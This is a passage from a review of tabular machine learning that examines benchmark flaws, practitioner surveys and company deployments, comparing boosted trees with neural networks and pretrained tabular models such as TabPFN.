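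The later history supports this weaker version. The first TabPFN appeared in 2022, three years before TabArena, and was trained on synthetic tables rather than contest data. Shared leaderboards may still have sped up later progress. Kim, Schambach and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks*, credit TabArena with spurring recent model development, though the models were already improving before it existed.

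### Leaks and tables that began as images

Poor benchmarks could also have misled researchers about which method was ahead. Audits have found several kinds of flaw, which do not all favour the same method.

Rubachev and colleagues found leakage in 11 of 100 common datasets and judged 25 of the 100 not to be naturally tabular. Some of these 25 are images with their pixels laid out in a row, and others are sets of similar measurements extracted from a recording. Another 13 datasets are either synthetic and not properly described or have no traceable source. Only four come from Kaggle contests, even though Kaggle has many tables from companies with a real problem to solve.

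Including flattened images and similar data in a benchmark probably favours networks, because the columns are all of one kind and often vary smoothly together. Gorishniy and colleagues made a similar point in 2021 about their own datasets. The bias matters most for TabZilla, where Rubachev and colleagues classed 12 of the 36 datasets as data of this kind.

Researchers have used two of the 11 leaky datasets, on electricity and eye movements, to illustrate why trees do well. Both still show that trees can fit sharp patterns more easily, but they are weaker evidence that fitting such patterns helps on new data.

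The overall effect of leakage on the comparison between tree models and neural networks is unclear. Tschalzev and colleagues (2025) found three more tables in the benchmark of Grinsztajn and colleagues with columns that leaked the target. They compared XGBoost, LightGBM, a plain fully connected network and TabM before and after removing those columns. Every model's score fell, and the ranking often changed, but which models moved up depended on the dataset.

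They traced some of these problems to the repository, OpenML, which treats any later upload under the same name as a newer version. As a result, Grinsztajn and colleagues sometimes picked a copy that someone had already altered. Simple data preparation could also change the result. On a table of New York taxi trips, for example, adding a column for the difference between two dates helped. Large gaps between models often shrank after such steps.

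### Random splits on data that change

Rubachev and colleagues made three temporal splits of each of their eight industrial datasets, using different periods of the record, and three random splits of the same size. On each split, they trained four models 15 times from different random starting points: XGBoost, a plain fully connected network, the same network with embeddings for numbers, and TabR, which looks up similar training rows.

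XGBoost's lead over the fully connected networks was larger under random splits on six of the eight datasets. The researchers suspect that XGBoost makes better use of information leaked from neighbouring moments in time. Random splits therefore probably biased earlier comparisons in favour of boosted trees, at least against simple networks.

Random splits also helped TabR, which beat the plain network on restaurant cooking times and insurance quotes, and beat XGBoost on weather forecasts. TabR looks up similar rows, which works better when some of them come from the same hour as the test row than when all of them are months old. So random splits do not favour trees over every kind of network. Grouped splits also changed the rankings in BeyondArena, but did not consistently favour trees or networks.

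### Hundreds of prepared columns

Companies often prepare many more columns than public datasets contain. Four of Rubachev and colleagues' eight datasets come from systems running at a large technology company and include the columns those systems use. One is used to predict journey times for a navigation app from 1,026 columns. The other four are from Kaggle, with columns based on Kaggle participants' advice. The table gives each method's average rank over the eight datasets under temporal splits. Methods could share a rank if their results did not clearly differ.

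| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Several fully connected networks with embeddings, averaged | 2.4 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 |
| One fully connected network with embeddings | 3.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 4.8 |
| Plain fully connected network | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA (looks up similar rows) | 5.6 |
| TabR (looks up similar rows) | 6.0 |
| Random forest | 7.8 |

TabR and ModernNCA had beaten boosted trees by a sizeable margin on earlier benchmarks, but here they did worse than even a plain network. Changes in the data over time may explain this, as may the many correlated or noisy columns, which make it harder to find rows that are similar in relevant ways. The experiment did not separate these two possible causes. The ranks of the top five methods varied so much from dataset to dataset that their order means little. XGBoost and the single network with embeddings had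 the same error on the navigation data, but the network was much better at predicting which shoppers would redeem an offer, and XGBoost was better at predicting loan defaults.

These results show which methods work with prepared columns, but not how much the preparation contributes. Tschalzev and colleagues measured that in 2024 by running the same models on their ten Kaggle datasets with three kinds of preparation. The standard version follows most benchmark studies, for example by filling missing numbers with the column's average. The expert version adds columns from a high-ranking solution, such as the average of a number within each category or a count of how often a category occurs. The last version also uses the test inputs to compute these columns, since contestants can see the inputs but not the labels.

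They tested three boosted-tree programs, three neural networks and a hybrid of a network and trees, with up to 100 rounds of tuning. They then submitted the predictions to Kaggle and noted where each would have finished on the final leaderboard. The table shows the percentage of teams that the best single model would have beaten in each of the six contests where the original solution used the test inputs.

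| What the contest predicted | Standard | Expert columns | Also using test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' access rights | 95.3% | 93.7% | 99.1% |
| Product categories | 89.6% | 87.1% | 92.3% |
| Customer satisfaction | 94.5% | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| Customer transactions | 51.8% | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Payment fraud | 66.2% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Drivers' insurance claims | 65.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

In the last three contests, adding columns designed by experts moved the best model from the middle of the field to near the top. Across all ten contests, these columns helped both trees and networks more, on average, than tuning did. With them, the gaps between models shrank and the ranking changed considerably.

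CatBoost had the best average result with standard preparation, but lost its lead once every model had the columns designed by experts. CatBoost computes counts, averages and combinations of categories internally, so in the standard test it effectively had prepared columns that the other models lacked. On a dataset of insurance claims, replacing each category with a number based on its average outcome moved XGBoost from the 40th percentile to the 99th. CatBoost, which does something similar automatically, was at the top with or without this change.

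Standard preparation therefore biases comparisons in favour of CatBoost over both networks and other boosted trees. Whether it favours trees in general is unknown. Networks improved a lot with columns designed by experts on the table of employees' access rights, which contains only categories. But most of the experts had worked mainly with boosted trees, so their columns may suit trees better than columns designed for networks would.

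The percentiles also exaggerate some of the gains, because a tiny improvement can move a model past hundreds of teams when thousands have nearly equal scores. The researchers ran each experiment only once, most of the contests came from finance, and none of the models was pretrained. Fu and colleagues later found that pretrained models also gain from columns that a language model constructs, so careful preparation still matters for them.

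### Weak tuning in a widely used benchmark

Weak tuning made networks look worse than they were in at least one influential study. In that study, McElfresh and colleagues allowed up to 30 settings per model and put tight limits on time and memory. In 2025, Tschalzev and colleagues retrained XGBoost and a plain fully connected network on the 36 TabZilla datasets, using 100 settings.

They also tried two ways of choosing the best setting. One used a single validation set, as in the original study. The other followed TabArena's method, but split the data into five parts and averaged five models, instead of eight of each. The table compares the results with the published ones. Log loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability, so lower values are better.

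| Model | Tuning | Average rank | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | New, five parts | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| Fully connected network | New, five parts | 2.10 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost | New, single validation set | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | Published | 5.56 | 0.39 |
| Fully connected network | New, single validation set | 6.09 | 0.40 |
| Fully connected network | Published | 10.79 | 0.96 |

With a single validation set, the larger search cut the network's average log loss by more than half, but XGBoost's by only 8%. With the five-part method, the network matched XGBoost's log loss, although XGBoost still ranked slightly better. Some of this last improvement came from averaging five models rather than from choosing better settings. The plain network now beat every published result on the benchmark, including those of boosted trees.

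Better tuning also weakened the evidence that trees do relatively better on tables with many rows per column. In the published results for these 36 datasets, the gap between the best network and the best trees had a correlation of 0.73 with the number of rows per column. With the retrained models and five-part validation, the correlation was −0.02. The original pattern may therefore have arisen partly because the networks were given too little time or too few settings on those tables.

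Underestimating the older models also made new ones look better by comparison. Several later papers compared their own network only with the published TabZilla scores, which a well-tuned plain network would also have beaten. The scores that biased the original study against networks could therefore make a new design look like a breakthrough. Audits of forecasting benchmarks found much the same problem with an untuned linear model.

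### Company tables full of text and codes

Pretrained networks lead the public benchmarks for small and medium tables, but Kim and colleagues found that the leading models did much worse on company data. They sampled 2,000 prediction tasks from internal data on sales, manufacturing and supply chains at SAP, the business software company where they work. After dropping tasks that a basic model solved almost perfectly or could hardly solve at all, they compared the remaining 557 with 260 tasks from six public benchmarks, including TabArena, and 16 from two industrial benchmarks.

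Most columns in the company tables hold text, categories or codes, while public benchmarks consist mainly of numbers. Values repeat more often in the company tables, and their test data differ more from their training data. Their targets also have more classes, and some classes are much rarer than others.

On the public tasks, the pretrained models TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 did very well. On the company tasks, models developed on public benchmarks fell behind even a random forest with default settings. SAP's own pretrained network, ConTextTab, did much better there. It passes text through a small language model and was trained on real tables instead of synthetic ones. The automated ensemble AutoGluon ranked about equally well on both collections.

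Numerical public benchmarks therefore seem to overstate how well some pretrained networks would do in a company. This bias favors particular networks rather than networks in general, since ConTextTab is also a network. It isn't clear how boosted trees would compare on properly prepared data, because all the models received only default preprocessing.

There are other reasons for caution. The company data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and SAP has an interest in showing that its model suits such data. The filter kept tasks that the basic model could predict, which may favour similar models. TabPFN-2.5 needed an add-on for targets with more than ten classes. The data were split at random unless a benchmark supplied its own split, even though the company data change over time. The comparison also predates TabPFN-3.5 and Kumo Tabular.

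Kim and colleagues give an example of why such tables are difficult. The material number 1000023 may mean a turbine at one company and a cardboard box at another, and the information that distinguishes them may be in a different table. A quantity of 5 may mean 5 pieces, tons or hours, depending on another column. A model trained on a single company's records can learn what that company's codes usually imply for the target. A pretrained model has to infer this from the rows it receives, and most public benchmarks hardly test whether it can.

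## Surveys of practitioners and reports from deployed systems

If published research has drifted away from practical needs, we would expect companies to still use older methods where newer ones lead the benchmarks. Surveys of practitioners roughly show whether they do. Reports from companies that run prediction systems help explain why, since a system that checks card payments, for example, has to do more than predict accurately.

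### The Kaggle surveys

The contest website Kaggle surveyed its members every year from 2017 to 2022. In 2019 and 2020 it asked which machine learning algorithms they used "on a regular basis" and let them select several. The table gives shares of all respondents, as listed in Business Over Broadway's *Top Machine Learning Algorithms, Frameworks, Tools and Products Used by Data Scientists* for 2019 and *Machine Learning Algorithms and the Data Pros Who Use Them* for 2020. Nearly 20,000 people answered the survey in 2019 and over 20,000 in 2020.

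| Method | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 69% | 59% |
| Decision trees or random forests | 58% | 49% |
| Boosted trees | 38% | 29% |
| Convolutional networks | 37% | 33% |
| Recurrent networks | 23% | 19% |
| Fully connected networks | 23% | 19% |
| Transformers | 6% | 7% |

Convolutional networks overtook boosted trees in 2020, but people mostly use convolutional networks for images, so this is weak evidence about tables. The shares of nearly all methods fell between the two surveys, and the median number of algorithms selected per respondent dropped from three to two. These declines more likely reflect a change in who answered than a sudden loss of interest in regression.

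Results also depend heavily on job title. In 2020, 57% of data scientists used boosted trees, about twice the share among all respondents, while 62% of machine learning engineers used convolutional networks. Kaggle (2019) limited its summary to the 21% of respondents employed as data scientists. They too used linear models most, followed by decision trees and random forests. Kaggle attributed this partly to these methods being easier to interpret.

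Kaggle (2022) surveyed 23,997 people from 173 countries, nearly 2,000 of them working data scientists, and reported that transformers were becoming more popular for images and text. For tables, it asked a panel of experts why boosted trees were dominant on Kaggle, taking the dominance itself for granted.

Kaggle's survey respondents chose to join the site and answer the survey, and many were still learning. They also saw boosted trees win Kaggle contests, which may have made them more likely than other analysts to use that method. The bigger problem is that the algorithm question did not ask what kind of data people used each method on. Someone who selected both XGBoost and convolutional networks may have used the first for loan records and the second for X-rays.

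JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results*, a later survey that more than 30,000 programmers answered in October and November 2024, shows how common such combinations are. Of those who trained or used machine learning models, 68% used scikit-learn (a general library that includes linear models and trees), 66% used PyTorch (the main library for neural networks), and 23% used XGBoost. Of the XGBoost users, 75% also used PyTorch. XGBoost's share had risen by one percentage point in a year and PyTorch's by six, so neural networks were gaining users without visibly taking them from boosted trees.

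### Boosted trees in British finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is more relevant because it counts uses instead of people and covers an industry that relies heavily on tables. It reports survey answers from 118 regulated firms, including 50 UK banks and 19 insurers. Boosted trees made up 32% of all the AI uses these firms reported, followed by transformers at 10%, with random forests and decision trees close behind.

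The survey did not split these figures by data type either, but firms did report what share of their AI in each department used foundation models (large pretrained models in general). The share was highest in legal departments (29%) and human resources (28%), where much of the work involves documents, compared with 17% across all departments. This pattern is consistent with banks using large pretrained models for text and boosted trees for records.

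The regulators published these results in November 2024, before pretrained networks took the lead on the main benchmarks for tables. The results therefore show what firms used when boosted trees were still a strong choice on accuracy alone, but not whether firms kept using them afterwards. *Is Boosting Still All You Need for Tabular Data?*, a practitioner's opinion from early 2026, concludes that boosting remains the pragmatic baseline for most people and that it is too early to say how much pretrained models will change practice.

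### What a deployed model needs besides accuracy

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) puts the time limit for a fraud check on a card payment at 2 milliseconds. CatBoost took 1.2 milliseconds on one CPU core, while four pretrained networks took between 151 and 1,275 milliseconds per batch on a data-centre GPU. Prior Labs says that TabPFN-3, with a stored record of the labelled rows, can use a million rows and answer in under a second. That is fast enough for a web page but may be too slow for a card payment.

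The type of processor also matters. In JetBrains' *Data Science*, a 2023 survey, 81% of data professionals said they used GPUs to train models. But a company trains a model only occasionally and may run it all day on many servers, often without GPUs. Tanna and colleagues report that pretrained networks are hard to use for tables because GPUs are expensive and some systems can use only ordinary processors.

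Companies also have to keep their models up to date. Half of the data professionals in the 2023 survey retrained or updated their models at least once a month. Pretrained networks that learn in context are easier to update, because an analyst can replace the labelled rows without retraining or tuning the network. Boosted trees usually need refitting, although this takes little time on a small table.

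#### Explaining a prediction

Banks need to explain their models to regulators and sometimes to customers. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. Among the British firms that used AI, 81% used some method of explanation. The most common method, used by 72%, was feature importance, which ranks the columns by how much they matter to the model overall. Shapley values, which split each prediction into contributions from the columns, were used by 64%.

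Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of default for the average customer and 40% for one applicant. Shapley values might assign 20 points of the 30-point difference to missed payments and 10 to a low balance. A column's share is the change in the prediction when the model is given that column's value, averaged over every order in which the columns could be revealed. With 20 columns there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of known and unknown values, so programs use shortcuts. For decision trees, there is a shortcut that is both fast and exact.

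Shapley values can be calculated for any model that makes predictions, including pretrained networks for tables. If they count as explanations, BARC's *Tabular Foundation Models Are Having Their Moment. Should You Pay Attention?* goes too far in objecting that these networks give users an answer but no explanation. Computing time is the more practical difficulty, because each explanation needs many predictions from a slow network. Prior Labs reports that storing the labelled rows makes the calculation up to 120 times faster for TabPFN-3. Even so, a bank may find it easier to defend a model whose individual trees or weights its staff can inspect.

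#### Missing columns and linked tables

Live data often differ from the training data in ways that no benchmark split reproduces. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes a case from Google's app store in which a few columns were always present in the training data but always missing from the live system's logs. Correcting this raised the app install rate on the store's main page by 2%. A better model would not have solved the problem, and might have made it worse by relying more on the missing columns.

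Several methods now handle ordinary missing values automatically. XGBoost learns where to send rows that have them, and TabPFN-3 receives a marker for every empty cell. A model that learns in context can also use a new column immediately, whereas boosted trees must be refitted first. Neither kind of model can detect from the numbers alone that a supplier has switched its prices from dollars to euros.

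Preparing a single table can be most of the work. Companies store customers, orders and products in separate tables, linked by identifiers. To predict which customers will leave, an analyst usually writes code that summarises the other tables in new columns, such as the number of orders in the past 30 days. Software Engineering Daily's *Foundation Models for Structured Data* (2026) describes business prediction as still depending largely on this manual work. It presents relational deep learning as an alternative, which treats the database as a graph that connects customers to their orders and orders to products. A neural network then combines the connected rows directly.

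*RelBench* (Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) compared a graph network that learned from linked tables with LightGBM trained on columns that an experienced data scientist had prepared by hand. The network gave better predictions overall and needed less than a tenth of the human work. Some of the researchers worked for a company that sells this technology, and the comparison used only one data scientist. Still, it suggests that a network's main benefit to a company may be the work it saves, which a benchmark of ready-made single tables can't measure.

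### Business data on which networks won early

Some companies, including ones that recommend products or choose advertisements, replaced older methods with neural networks years before tabular foundation models existed. In their data, the most informative columns are often identifiers with millions of possible values.

Google's app store had over a million apps in 2016. A decision tree can isolate one app with a yes-or-no split, but it would need an enormous number of splits to treat each app separately. A neural network can learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every app. At 32 numbers per app, a million apps need 32 million weights, which is feasible if there are billions of visits to train on. Apps that appeal to similar people end up with similar embeddings, so the network can recommend an app to someone who has never seen anything by its developer.

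In *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems*, Cheng, Koc and colleagues (2016) described a deployed app recommender that added a fully connected network with embeddings to a linear model using hand-made combinations of columns. In a live experiment, the combined model increased app installations by 3.9% over the linear model alone. They trained it on more than 500 billion examples and started each new version from the previous one's weights because training from scratch took too long. They also cut the time to score a batch of apps from 31 to 14 milliseconds by dividing the work among several threads. The experiment did not include boosted trees, so it shows only that adding the network improved on a linear model.

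When a customer books a ride with Uber, a route planner adds up the expected time for each stretch of road, and a second model corrects the total using the time of day, the location and other information. Uber used XGBoost for this correction for several years, and its engineers modified the program to handle ever larger models and datasets. Hu, Cirit and colleagues (2022) report in *DeepETA* that scaling it further eventually became impractical. Any replacement had to be clearly more accurate, return a prediction within a few milliseconds, and work for food deliveries as well as rides.

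The network that replaced XGBoost at Uber uses a fast form of attention. It sorts every numerical input into bins with equal numbers of trips and learns an embedding for each bin. The engineers found this more accurate than feeding in the numbers directly, even though binning discards information. Networks on public tables also improved when researchers gave numerical columns embeddings that made abrupt changes easier to learn. Most of the Uber network's weights are in lookup tables, and the model stays fast despite its size because each prediction uses only a tiny fraction of them.

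Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in Amazon's *DeepAR* paper, trained one recurrent network on many related time series and reported errors about 15% lower than those of the best earlier methods. One dataset contained weekly sales of more than 500,000 Amazon products. The network could forecast sales of a product with only a few weeks of history by using seasonal patterns from similar products, much as in the M5 contest three years later. The paper compared the network mainly with statistical methods and other recurrent networks, again leaving out boosted trees.

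All three companies had far more rows than a typical business table, and many related prediction tasks within one system, such as recommending different apps, timing trips in different cities or forecasting different products. What the network learned from one app or product could help with another, so each company's own records partly substituted for pretraining on outside data. This fits the view that networks need transferable data, and suggests that a company can sometimes supply it from its own records.

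The companies also had engineers to build and maintain these systems. In Kaggle's 2019 survey, over 40% of data scientists worked in teams of fewer than five people, who could hardly have rewritten XGBoost or designed a network around a limit of a few milliseconds. Published cases are also one-sided, because a company whose network loses to boosted trees has little reason to write a paper about it. These examples therefore show that networks could win on business data, but not how often they did.

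### Pretrained models in companies in 2026

The software company SAP made the largest known commitment to pretrained networks for tables when it bought Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN. Stan (2026) reported in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* that the purchase closed in July. SAP (2026) says it has committed more than €1 billion to expanding Prior Labs, which will continue to operate independently.

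In September, SAP began offering TabPFN-3.5 Plus to customers through its AI Core service. SAP suggests using the model to predict late payments, supplier risks and which customers will leave. It claims that the model makes accurate predictions from company data without preprocessing, and calls it the most accurate available, based on TabArena and BeyondArena. The announcement gives no results from customers. SAP's own researchers had found that an earlier TabPFN did much worse on company tables than on public ones, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that the new model is accurate on raw company data.

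Prior Labs also reports more than three million downloads of its software and over 200 published applications. Downloads overstate use because automated systems may download the same package many times. Published applications are better evidence of interest among researchers than of use in business.

The news site Le Fil IA (2026), summarising a post by Amazon, reports that Amazon Connect Customer, the company's customer-service product, led the development of Amazon's own model, Mitra-v2, and is adopting it to estimate how likely a business event is from a customer's past interactions. Amazon does not depend on another company's licence or prices for this model, so its choice may not indicate what its customers will do.

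Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also uses forecasts to run its own services. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, cite cases from the database services DynamoDB and Redshift and from Athena, which runs queries on stored data. Demand forecasts let such services add computing capacity before they need it and plan how much to buy. These cases show that forecasting is valuable to AWS, but they don't show that pretrained models forecast better than the methods they replaced.

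Zhang and colleagues also argue that pretrained models could make prediction an ordinary part of a database query. Today an analyst typically exports data, trains a model and sets up a separate system to run it. With a pretrained model, the query could collect the labelled rows and return predictions for the rest. This could appeal to companies with few machine learning specialists, even where a carefully tuned LightGBM model would be slightly more accurate.

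### Distilling a pretrained network into boosted trees

A company may be able to combine a neural network's accuracy with a tree model's speed through distillation, in which a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the predictions of another model, the teacher. Tanna and colleagues used pretrained networks as teachers and boosted trees as students. The network runs only while the company prepares the trees, which then handle live requests on an ordinary processor.

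The teacher's probabilities can contain more information than the recorded outcomes. Two customers may both have repaid their loans, but the teacher might give one a 5% chance of default and the other 45%. A student trained on these probabilities can learn that the second customer was riskier.

This doesn't work if the teacher's input includes the labels it has to predict, because a network that learns in context can copy them. Tanna and colleagues found that the network then gives the true class more than 99.9% probability. They therefore divided the training rows into five parts and had the teacher predict each part using only the labels of the other four.

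They tested the method on 153 classification tables with a median of 3,196 rows. They scored the models by AUC (also called AUROC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. TabICLv2 was the teacher for the distilled model in the table.

| Model | Average AUC | Time per prediction batch | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.908 | 151 ms | GPU |
| XGBoost distilled from TabICLv2 | 0.882 | 1.9 ms | Ordinary |
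| CatBoost | 0.876 | 1.2 ms | Ordinary |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | not given | Ordinary |

Tanna and colleagues emphasise that the student kept 96.5% of the best teacher's AUC, but random guessing would keep more than half. CatBoost is a more useful comparison because a company could use it without any teacher. The student's AUC was 0.006 higher than CatBoost's, about a fifth of the teacher's lead over CatBoost. It beat CatBoost on only 51% of the tables, though its wins were on average about twice as large as its losses.

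Even this small gain may disappear against a stronger baseline. The researchers describe the CatBoost baseline as tuned in the abstract, but according to the methods section, they used the same baseline settings on every table. Tuning CatBoost separately for each table could easily improve its score by more than 0.006. The researchers also ran each experiment only once.

Distillation helped most on tables with few columns. The gain over CatBoost was 0.011 on tables with up to 21 columns and 0.001 on wider ones. On a table of internet advertisements with 1,558 columns, CatBoost scored 0.978, the teacher 0.972 and the student 0.950. In a separate check on five small tables, a neural-network student did better when it learned from the recorded labels than from the teacher's probabilities, which casts some doubt on the value of those probabilities. For now, a company that needs very fast predictions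 from a narrow table can try distillation with little effort, but the student loses most of the pretrained network's lead over CatBoost.

### Licences

Some models have freely available weights but restrict commercial use. Prior Labs released TabPFN-3 under a licence that permits research and internal evaluation, and sells enterprise licences separately. A bank can test the model on its own loan records, but it needs a commercial agreement before using it to approve loans. XGBoost and LightGBM have no such restriction, so an analyst can move from testing to deployment without negotiating a licence.

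Companies have alternatives to the models with restrictive licences. Amazon released Mitra-v2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and *TabICLv2* also presents its model as open. Licensing may still slow adoption if companies can't freely deploy the best-known model.

Habit may further slow the adoption of neural networks for tabular data. In the JetBrains survey of late 2024, 27% of Python developers said they learned about new tools from AI assistants, up from 19% a year earlier. Simon Willison, a software developer who commented on the results, noted that these assistants favoured libraries with many existing examples. An analyst who asked one how to predict loan defaults would probably have received code for XGBoost.
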